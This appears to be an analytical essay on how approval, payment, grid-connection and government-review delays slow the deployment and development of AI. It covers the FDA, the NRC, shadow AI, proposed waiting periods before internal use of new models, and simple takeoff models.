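Electronic records are another case in which much work can remain after a successful subsidy. Hospitals bought the systems, but Changaris and Niameh report that clinicians often spend one to two hours on records and documentation for every hour with patients. Early evaluations suggest that AI note-taking can cut documentation time by 20 to 30 per cent, so hospitals are now buying it partly to deal with the burden of electronic records.

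## Ways round the approval steps, and AI used to speed them

A doctor who doesn't want to wait for the hospital to buy an approved AI product can ask a chatbot on a phone. No regulator has to approve this, and the hospital may never find out. If people can do a lot of high-stakes work this way, long approval times slow AI deployment less than they seem to. They would also matter less if regulators used AI to finish their work sooner.

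### Chatbots in professional work

American law defines a medical device largely by the use its maker intends. Software sold for diagnosing heart disease is therefore a device, while a chatbot sold for answering questions and drafting text generally isn't, even if it could suggest a diagnosis. The FDA also doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine, so a doctor may consult a chatbot about a patient much as they would a textbook.

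Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners in early 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. A fifth already used ChatGPT or similar tools at work, and 28 per cent of those who described their use had asked for possible diagnoses. Heartflow took eleven years after FDA permission to reach a similar share of coronary CT scans, although its figure counts scans, while the survey counts any doctor who uses a chatbot, even occasionally.

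This route works for a great deal of advice, because a professional reads each answer and takes responsibility for it, but not for work that nobody checks. A chatbot on a phone doesn't receive every scan the hospital takes, and the hospital can't bill an insurer for the chatbot's answers.

Penalties for mistakes haven't stopped people from using AI to speed up approval steps. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented, and courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other cases. Insurance may be a stronger limit. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can use to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies, and a firm without that cover has good reason to keep a person checking the output.

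### Unapproved AI in power, water and telecoms

Infrastructure operators are a harder test because they control dangerous equipment and work under strict security rules. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 managers at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. The paper uses "shadow AI" to mean AI that staff use without their organisation's approval.

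Managers at all but one of the organisations said the use of unapproved AI tools was common. One put the share of people using them at "close to 80 or 90%". The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early on. Staff used chatbots to draft reports, look up regulations and help write code, and some had uploaded engineering drawings or regulatory submissions. At one organisation, software that monitors for leaks of sensitive data raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

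Slow approval was one reason staff used public AI tools. One manager said that an organisation working in five-year planning cycles can't move fast enough to use a new technology. Many employers later supplied an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, but some staff kept using the public ones.

Nobody reported unapproved AI agents or unapproved AI in a safety-critical system, though senior managers may not know everything their staff do and have reason to play down what they do know. The finding is still plausible, because connecting AI to a pumping station takes special access, whereas pasting a document into a chatbot does not. But that requirement doesn't stop people who already have the access, such as system administrators. Some interviewees said administrators used unapproved AI too, and one said that they "can install anything".

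The organisations had seen no major incident, and several preferred monitoring unapproved AI to banning it, because they thought a ban would push staff to use it on their own phones. A serious accident might change their minds. For now, staff seem to be quickly adopting unapproved AI for the paperwork around high-stakes systems, but not for running them.

### Software outside the definition of a device

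A developer can also design a medical product so that the FDA has no authority over it. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

FDA guidance from 2022 treats software that warns of a time-critical condition such as sepsis as a device. Yet hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis tool for years without FDA clearance when the company Prenosis won the first FDA authorisation for an AI sepsis test in April 2024.

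The tool stayed in use even after outside researchers showed in 2021 how many cases it missed, and Epic then rebuilt it. An unreviewed tool can therefore influence urgent decisions about many patients, at least while the FDA chooses not to act.

The exclusion is much less useful for AI that works alone. Software that reads heart scans can't qualify, because it analyses images. Software that decides without a doctor doesn't qualify either, and when a neural network's advice comes without reasons, a doctor can't easily check its basis. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance for some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, but the doctor still has to be able to review the recommendation. A court could find the maker or the hospital liable for an injury whether or not the software counts as a device.

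### Places with lighter rules

Drug companies already choose countries partly for speed. In Australia, a company can start many early trials by notifying the national regulator once an ethics committee approves them, without waiting for the regulator to evaluate the data. China has attracted more and more trials. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, reports that the United States is still losing ground to China, and that the American health department has responded with a plan called Operation Trialblazer. This somewhat supports Shulman's view that rivalry pushes governments to loosen their rules, even in medicine.

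But the regulator at home may reject foreign trial results. Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent asked the FDA to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, based on a trial run entirely in China. In February 2022 the agency's advisers voted 14 to 1 to ask for another trial, and the FDA declined to approve the drug the next month. The trial had included no American patients and had not compared sintilimab with the treatment used in the US at the time.

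Developers of medical AI can also move abroad. In 2025 the Shanghai company Synyi AI opened a trial clinic in Saudi Arabia where software questions patients and proposes treatment for about 30 respiratory illnesses. A human doctor still had to approve each treatment plan. American states can also offer lighter rules, as Utah has for AI prescriptions.

A place with lenient rules can in principle let AI do any kind of medical work, but only for patients who live there or can travel. There may also be fewer such places than Shulman's argument suggests. Many poorer countries lack the staff to assess medical AI and rely on American or European approval, so they have to wait for those slower regulators. Zhou and Gattinger (2024) warn in *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* that such approval may not suit local patients.

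### When the buyer is also the authority

Armed forces can skip more steps than anyone else, because one organisation decides what it needs, pays for it, tests it and approves its use. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video with machine learning. Eight months later, in December, analysts in the Middle East were using the software. Heartflow waited longer than that for the FDA's first decision alone.

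A 2023 Pentagon directive required senior officials to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. But it let the deputy secretary of defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need, a condition that is easy to meet in a war.

Accidents are also less likely to end a military programme. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew, but the Patriot remained in service. Soldiers and their families have limited rights to sue, and a commander who expects an attack may accept a risk that no civil regulator would. The most dangerous work can therefore go ahead by this route with little to stop it except the military's own judgement.

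This way round approval doesn't extend far into civilian life, or even into military medicine. In 2017 Congress considered letting the Pentagon authorise unapproved medical products for its troops, but instead told the FDA to give those products priority.

Evidence from government projects can still help a civilian product later. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American commercial reactors, finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse data from reactors authorised by the Energy or Defense Department. Lawmakers and outside groups had raised concerns about the change (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). If the approach works, a company could gather evidence under a government customer's rules and then spend less time producing it for the civil regulator. Evidence from a military AI system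 could help a civilian one in the same way, but only if the two systems do similar work in similar conditions.

### Updating a cleared device without a new application

A company also needs a new clearance if it changes its cleared software in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. At the 2024 median of 151 days per review, two such updates a year would take about ten months of review in total.

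Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed a way to avoid this, called a predetermined change control plan. In its application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result the new version must reach, and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release any update covered by it without applying again.

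The company with the heart-scan program might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the company to test the update on at least 500 scans from that scanner that weren't used in training, and to show that it is at least as accurate as the current version. If the update passes, the company can release it immediately. If the company wants the program to look for lung cancer as well, it has to apply again, because that is a new use.

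Fewer than a quarter of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised in recent years came with one of these plans. Writing a plan adds work to the first application, and the maker has to predict what it will want to change. Predicting this is feasible for a program that gets more data of the same kind, but much harder for one built on a general-purpose model, which its supplier may replace within months with one that behaves differently. The plans also don't speed up a product's first approval, or the payment and hospital decisions that follow.

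### What AI has changed at the FDA

The FDA launched its AI assistant, Elsa, for all staff in June 2025. It reads, summarises and drafts documents, compares drug labels and helps choose which factories to inspect. Makary, then the commissioner, said one reviewer now did in six minutes what had taken "two to three days". RAPS (2025) found that other FDA officials had mixed impressions of the tool.

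Even if the six minutes are typical of some tasks, they are a poor guide to the length of the whole review. Removing three days from a ten-month review shortens it by about 1 per cent. Saving three days on each of ten tasks done one after another would shorten it by about a month. But if several reviewers work in parallel, much of the time saved may not shorten the review, because it still has to wait for the slowest work to finish.

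*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes a newer version of Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, from May 2026. It can search more than 40 previously separate FDA data systems, so a reviewer looking at an implant can ask about earlier submissions, similar devices and reported injuries in one place. Athni expects this to save time but gives no measured reduction in review times. Early users had found that Elsa invented studies. Athni warns that an error could now spread from one stage of a review to the next, and that checking for such errors could make reviews longer.

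The FDA reported 148 per cent more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). This figure measures how widely the agency has adopted AI and doesn't show whether it makes decisions faster. The agency's chief AI officer has since left.

Staff losses make any effect of AI on review times harder to see. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and then rehired some of them. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). AI may be helping the remaining staff keep up without shortening anyone's wait. The fastest recent reviews, under the national priority vouchers, were fast largely because the agency put a few drugs first.

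### AI in nuclear licensing

In a nuclear licensing test that the Department of Energy (2026) described in March, AI from the company Everstar turned a safety analysis for a generic reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application. This took one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. The tool also listed missing information, and an expert then checked the result.

This was a single document, for a reactor that nobody was applying to build, and the project's sponsors reported the result themselves. Still, it is good evidence that AI can greatly shorten drafting. If such a document took five weeks to write and the review then took 18 months, writing it in a day would cut the total time by about 6 per cent. A real application contains many more pages, so the saving would be larger if the same people had to write them one after another.

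The NRC has its own tool, SimplifAI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a set of slides by Nakanishi, explains how staff use it when a plant asks to raise its output. Such a request can involve about 120 technical areas and 17 branches of the agency. The tool checks whether the application is complete, finds similar past cases and compares the new request with questions reviewers asked before. The slides give a goal of finishing these reviews in under 12 months but do not report any time saved by the tool.

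Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, has said that AI is cutting months off reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Reviews have certainly become faster. In June 2026 the NRC renewed the licences of two reactors at the Hatch plant in Georgia after a review of under 12 months, compared with an average of about two and a half years for earlier renewals of that kind (Nuclear News, 2026, *Hatch SLR approved by NRC in under 12 months*).

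But the NRC changed many other things at the same time. The Hatch renewals used a new, streamlined process. A 2025 presidential order gave the agency 18 months to decide on new reactors, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits process changes, such as running reviews in parallel, with cutting up to eight months from construction permit schedules. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counts 47 regulations that the NRC is revising at once, and questions whether the agency has properly considered their combined effect on safety.

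AI's share of the improvement is therefore unknown, and there are few completed reviews to estimate it from. The NRC completed no major licensing actions for new reactors in five of the nine quarters from April 2024 to June 2026. Larger claims about AI's effect are projections. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, estimates that AI could cut review time by 65 per cent and labour by up to 77 per cent, and says that achieving this would take political will.

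The NRC also has fewer people to do the work. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency lost a net 500 or so staff between July 2024 and June 2026, while expecting many more applications. In 2024 Congress let the agency hire directly and pay more, but two years later it had used neither power. It had spent $335,000 on bonuses for 18 people.

### Decisions that the law leaves to people

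A review involves more than reading and drafting, because an official has to make the decision and answer for it. The Atomic Energy Act gives people whose interests are affected by a reactor licence the right to request a hearing, and they need time to read the application and prepare their case. A company that disagrees with the FDA can appeal within the agency and then go to court. AI helps each side write its arguments faster, but the other side still has the right to reply, and the judge still has other cases to hear.

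The law usually specifies who must decide but is much less specific about how long they must think. An official could meet the legal requirement by signing an AI-written evaluation after a few minutes. That would save a lot of time, but the human decision would add little protection. Athni also worries that reviewers who rely on AI summaries will gradually lose the skill to notice errors in them.

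Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, has the more modest aim of using AI to reduce the time inspectors spend on administration and help reviewers find information sooner, without weakening the agency's independence, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. If AI stays in that role, it will reduce the hours staff work on a review more than the review's total duration.

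### When applications become cheap to write

AI also helps applicants, who may then send more applications. The toy agency's ten reviewers decide ten files a year in total. If AI doubles their speed, they can decide 20. But if AI also makes applications so easy to write that 30 arrive each year, the queue grows by ten files a year.

The US National Institutes of Health found that some scientists were submitting very large numbers of grant applications, possibly with the help of AI. One sent more than 40 in a single round. Since September 2025, the agency has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher. The cap limits reviewers' workload but also excludes some good proposals.

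Companies can overwhelm a regulator with applications even without using AI. By a deadline in September 2020, companies had applied to the FDA to sell more than six million tobacco and vaping products, about 4.5 million of them from a single company. The FDA dealt with most of these applications within about a year, largely by checking for certain essential evidence and refusing applications that lacked it. AI could do that kind of check very quickly.

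One vaping company that the FDA turned down in September 2021 challenged the decision in court, and the Supreme Court ruled only in April 2025, mostly in the agency's favour. Other applications stayed in the queue for years. R Street Institute's *From Queue to Quality* (2026) says the agency's tobacco centre has a history of taking years to decide, and recommends AI to help speed up decisions.

A similar flood of applications is less likely for new drugs, because each application costs millions of dollars in fees and needs clinical trials, which AI can't carry out. The NRC charges many applicants for its reviewers' time, which also discourages weak proposals. A flood is more likely for software devices, since many clear the 510(k) route with a small study of stored scans and a much lower fee. Submissions may also become harder to review. FDA officials report more submissions that combine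 AI with data from routine medical care, according to Eglovitch, and reviewers have to judge whether those methods are sound.

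## Do institutional waits reach AI development itself?

The claim that capability can outrun deployment depends on AI companies being able to use new models in their own research without anyone's permission. But they still need electricity, and a new grid connection can take longer than a drug review. In 2026 the US government also began deciding when some of the strongest models could go on sale. These waits affect takeoff speed only if they leave researchers with less computing power or weaker models.

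### How a large site gets connected

Suppose a company wants 500 megawatts for a new data centre, about the output of a mid-sized power station. It applies to the local utility, pays a deposit, and usually has to show that it controls the land.

The utility's engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid at its busiest hours. They rerun it with each important line or transformer out of service in turn, because the grid has to keep working without any one of them. Further studies cover sudden faults. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power after a line fault, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once.

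The engineers can design the substation and any upgrades, and estimate their cost, only after these studies show what the grid needs. The company then signs an agreement and puts up money, and the utility orders the equipment and builds. A large transformer alone can take more than two years to arrive. If another project in line drops out, the engineers may have to redo their studies, because that project was going to share the grid or pay for part of the work.

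The best national figures on these waits cover power plants, which go through similar studies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the median time from request to operation was almost five years for plants completed in 2023, up from less than two years for those completed in 2008. Comparable medians for data centres are hard to find. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, gives rough estimates of one to three years to build a data centre and five to 15 years to build the grid infrastructure it may need. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, told developers that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years.

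Much of this wait is a queue, and many of the requests in it will never lead to a connection. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that data centres had asked the Dallas utility Oncor for 293 gigawatts by the end of September, about nine times the highest load its system has ever carried. Texas now sorts large customers into classes before studying their requests, and in December it audits whether developers described their projects truthfully. Removing speculative requests would help the serious ones even if no new power lines were built.

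Delivering the electricity is a harder problem. In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if the new customers cut their use when demand peaks, for about 0.25 per cent of the year.

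Some grid operators now offer that bargain. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has ordered PJM, the operator for the mid-Atlantic region, to offer new services for data centres built beside power plants. One of them, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*, is "non-firm", which means the operator can interrupt the supply. A rich company can buy batteries and generators to cover the interruptions, so money can shorten the wait even though it can't speed up the studies.

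Washington has tried to speed up the process. Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers* describes how the Department of Energy told FERC to write the first federal rules for connecting large customers, with a proposed national threshold of 20 megawatts. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional operators to reform their own rules or defend them, and Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* gives 17 August as the deadline for their replies. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) contrasts this approach with FERC's national rule for connecting power plants, which led to a long round of filings and lawsuits.

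The drawback of avoiding a national rule is that each region keeps its own. *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reported that by 30 November developers still had no federal fast lane and faced rules more fractured than ever.

### Generating power on site

Companies with enough money have a strong reason not to wait. Gillett puts the cost of Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, which will train OpenAI's models, at well over $40 billion, and its power demand at 1.2 gigawatts. If equipment worth $40 billion lasts five years, each idle month wastes about $670 million, so even very expensive electricity is worth buying to avoid a delay.

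In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took over an empty factory in Memphis, brought in gas turbines on trailers, and had 100,000 AI chips running after 122 days. A new substation began supplying 150 megawatts from the grid in May 2025, about 11 months after the company announced the site. Without the turbines, most of the chips would have had to wait for the substation.

xAI gained some of its speed by running the turbines without an air permit, arguing that they were temporary. Environmental groups counted as many as 35 turbines. In July 2025, the county issued a permit for 15 of them.

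A large permanent gas plant normally needs its permit before construction starts. The applicant may have to collect up to a year of air measurements, model how the exhaust will spread, and show that the plant will use the best available pollution controls. Federal law then gives the permitting agency up to a year to decide on a complete application. Money can pay for the modelling and for cleaner equipment, but it can't shorten the measurement period. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would let companies start building the parts of a site that emit nothing while they wait for the permit.

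Gas turbines are scarce too. At the end of 2025, the manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of them and was expanding its output to about 20 gigawatts a year, so a new customer would wait roughly four years. A company can pay for an earlier place in line, but someone else then waits longer, much as with the FDA's priority vouchers. Manufacturers do expand when prices are high, but that also takes years.

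Smaller engines and fuel cells come sooner. Bloom Energy said in 2025 that it had supplied fuel cells to an Oracle data centre in 55 days. But these tend to cost more per unit of electricity, and a site running on gas still needs a pipeline. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by the biggest technology companies.

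Money has clearly shortened the wait for electricity at individual sites. It is less clear that money can do this for the whole industry, since the companies are all bidding for the same turbines, transformers and electricians. Their projects also keep growing, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it.

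How much this slows AI depends on what drives progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. Eth and Davidson consider it plausible that progress could accelerate without new chips, but the model rules this out by assuming that software improvements depend on the computing power available for experiments. A company short of power can also move chips from serving customers to research.

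### Washington's review of new models

The second possible wait is government review. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, notes that the order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) says the industry had wondered whether Anthropic was a special case. The release of OpenAI's next model suggested that it wasn't. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations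 vetted by the government. *From laissez faire to licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this the best way to reach a wider release but objected to making such vetting the long-term norm.

Critics object more to how the government imposes these waits than to their length. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that a president can't require permits for AI models unless a law allows it, and that courts would soon block any attempt. But the Commerce Department didn't need a new permit, because it could use export law.

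The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls this system arbitrary because it acts after release and follows no visible rule. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary" framework in early August and declined to publish it.

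Secrecy prevents developers from preparing their evidence in advance, as it does aircraft makers that use neural networks. It also gives officials much power over the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. RANE adds that slower releases could help Chinese competitors.

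In September, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. By December, the White House had given developers until the 31st to hire outside safety auditors.

### Release and internal use

The waits described so far don't necessarily slow a company's research. While officials spend 30 days testing a model, its developer can keep using it to design the next one. A delayed release may reduce the revenue the company has to spend on chips, but in the short run it may also leave more chips for research, since fewer are needed to serve customers.

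Rules on release could even widen the gap between the models a company has and the models it releases. If releasing a model risks a dispute with the government and using it privately does not, a company has more reason to keep its best model private.

A rule on companies' internal use of AI models would directly affect AI research. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act goes furthest in this direction of three bills before Congress. Under the act, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

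The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it too would let the government block dangerous models. An earlier version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

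### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei's November proposal also covers internal use. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend this period substantially. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own.

Unlike a drug company waiting for approval, an AI company could keep doing research with its previous model during this period and train the next one. It could also run more copies of the previous model to partly make up for its lower quality.

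The wait would therefore matter most when models are improving quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 150 days after the government made it withdraw an earlier Fable. If a model generation lasts about 150 days, the waits compare with it as follows.

| Wait | Length | What has to wait | Length in model generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise | 14 days | Use of the new model to improve later ones | 0.1 |
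| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 19 days | Sales | 0.1 |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days | Public release | Up to 0.2 |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days | Use of the new model to improve later ones | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Start of most SAFE AI Act measures | 18 months after passage | The rules themselves | 3.6 |
| New grid infrastructure | 5 to 15 years | More grid power for a site that needs it | 12 to 36 |

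OpenAI has moved faster, going from GPT-5.6 in June through GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in November. At about 75 days per generation, a 90-day wait would always keep its researchers at least one model behind. If AI research sped up until a new generation arrived every month, even a 60-day wait would put them two models behind.

Forecasters have tried to estimate the total effect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, modelled a 60 to 90 day wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the median result of Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence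 by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay can exceed the wait because slower research at each stage delays later stages too.

These results agree closely, but they are based on the same model of takeoff, so the second is only a weak check on the first. Lifland also says his figures are very uncertain.

Several critics want much stronger measures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of the loop from dangerous capabilities, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland supports waiting periods but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown.

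In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, because it would shrink the whole research effort rather than only hold back its newest tool. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), from the same group, rate such a cap as similar to or slightly better than a waiting period, and would ideally use both.

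### What would make a wait hold

A company that waits alone gives its competitors a chance to overtake it. Anthropic has changed its safety policy for this reason. An earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. In the third version, Anthropic separates its own plans from what the whole industry should do, citing a "collective action problem".

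Amodei thinks good practices can still spread voluntarily. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. This may work for outside evaluation, which takes little time, but is less likely to work for a waiting period, which delays more research as models become more useful for it.

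In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the sceptic Giansiracusa says there is "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never join one. Musk later backed Amodei's September call to slow down, according to Axios, though endorsing a slowdown is far easier than carrying one out. A law that applied to every American developer would remove the fear of losing to a domestic rival, and a company couldn't shorten a fixed legal period by spending more.

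The law would have to say exactly when the waiting period starts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company file a fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so the company can't later swap in a different version. For a set number of days after filing, perhaps ten at first and later as many as 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing.

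This would create a fixed lag. A company with more chips could file new versions every day, but the newest one its researchers could use would always be at least ten days old. The proposal also compares each model with the last one to finish its wait, which stops a company from splitting one big improvement into many steps that are each too small to count.

The exemption for safety testing is a weak point, because engineers who test how well a new model writes code will learn things that help them build the next one. An auditor would need to see what staff do with the model, which is a good reason to combine the wait with evaluators inside the company. A fine would also have to exceed what the company would gain by cheating, and a few months' lead in AI could be worth billions of dollars.

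Dwarkesh Patel wants the waiting period to begin only when the company releases the model to the public (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). He reasons that a company unwilling to risk letting the public use a model should certainly not let that model build its successor. This rule would stop companies from keeping their best models private while using them for research. It would also turn every delay in release into a delay in research, so a 30-day government review followed by a 60-day wait would hold the model back from research for 90 days. Officials who could block a release for political reasons would then have the same power over the company's research.

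The government isn't ready to run such a system. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for regulation and found that it described the limits on state law in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Paying for skilled evaluators and research into better tests could make a waiting period much harder to evade, but it wouldn't make the period shorter.

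An American law would not bind foreign developers. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research. If that is right, a wait of two or three months is unlikely to end America's lead. Lifland doesn't think the lead is long enough for the many years of slowdown that he believes safety requires, so he considers an agreement with China necessary.

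## What the delays do to forecasts of AI

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to read heart scans as well as the best cardiologists by 2028, and knows that approval and payment take about six years for a novel product. A reasonable first guess is that hospitals will use it routinely in about 2034. It would be a mistake to add the same delay to the date when AI overtakes human AI researchers, because AI companies don't need Medicare's agreement to use their own models. The effect of a delay depends on how much of the process it takes up and on whether further progress has to wait for it.

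### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to any chain of serial steps. If a share f of the original time goes a times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process goes S times faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

As a grows, f/a shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f). With f = 0.4, the limit is 1.67.

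Drug development is close to this case. Discovery takes roughly 66 months, and human trials and review take another 97, so discovery is about 40 per cent of the total time.

| Speed of discovery | Discovery | Whole path | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 66 months | 163 months | 1 |
| 3.7 times faster, as Insilico reported | 18 months | 115 months | 1.42 |
| 10 times faster | 7 months | 104 months | 1.57 |
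| 100 times faster | Under 1 month | 98 months | 1.67 |

Increasing the speedup from ten times to a hundred times saves only six months. Raising f saves much more time. If AI also made the steps that fill half of the trial and review time ten times faster, the whole path would take 60 months. A forecaster therefore learns more from asking which steps AI can speed up than from asking how capable it will be.

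Amdahl's law gives the length of one project and doesn't limit how many projects run at once. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, discusses it alongside Gustafson's law, which is based on the observation that people with more processors tend to take on more work. A company that discovers drugs faster could put ten drugs into trials instead of one, which would raise throughput even though each one still spent eight years in trials and review.

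Liang applies the same reasoning to office work. He assumes that AI handles routine decisions and that people must make the novel ones and check the results, so doubling the size of a task still doubles the human effort. His simulations depend on these assumptions and don't test them, and the share of decisions that need a person may fall quickly as models improve. The model also covers only thinking, so clinical trials and regulatory approval would add further delay.

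### A lag that shifts the curve

Suppose AI capability C grows at a steady rate g, and hospitals always use what was available L years earlier. The capability in use is then:

C(t − L) = exp(−gL) × C(t)

The hospitals' curve is the frontier curve moved L years to the right, and it grows at the same rate. If capability doubles every year and the lag is two years, hospitals always have a quarter of the capability that the best laboratories have, although the absolute gap keeps growing.

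A change in the lag changes the growth rate. If reforms cut the lag by six months every year, the technology in hospitals improves one and a half times as fast as the frontier until the cuts stop. Someone watching only the hospitals could mistake this catch-up for faster progress in AI. If a growing queue adds six months to the lag every year, the technology in hospitals improves half as fast as the frontier.

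### A lag inside the loop

The result is very different if AI must finish a waiting period before it can help improve the next AI. Let x be capability, and suppose that the rate of improvement depends on the capability that existed L years ago:

dx/dt = k·x(t − L)

To find the growth rate, try a solution of the form x = exp(gt). It works if:

g = k·exp(−gL)

Without a lag, g equals k. If k is 1 per year, a two-year lag reduces g from 1 to about 0.43, so capability multiplies by about 1.5 each year instead of 2.7. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how fast real AI improves. The table also includes a faster loop, with k = 4.

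| Lag | Growth rate, k = 1 | Doubling time | Growth rate, k = 4 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8 months | 4.00 | 2 months |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 10 months | 2.27 | 4 months |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 15 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 20 months | 0.80 | 10 months |

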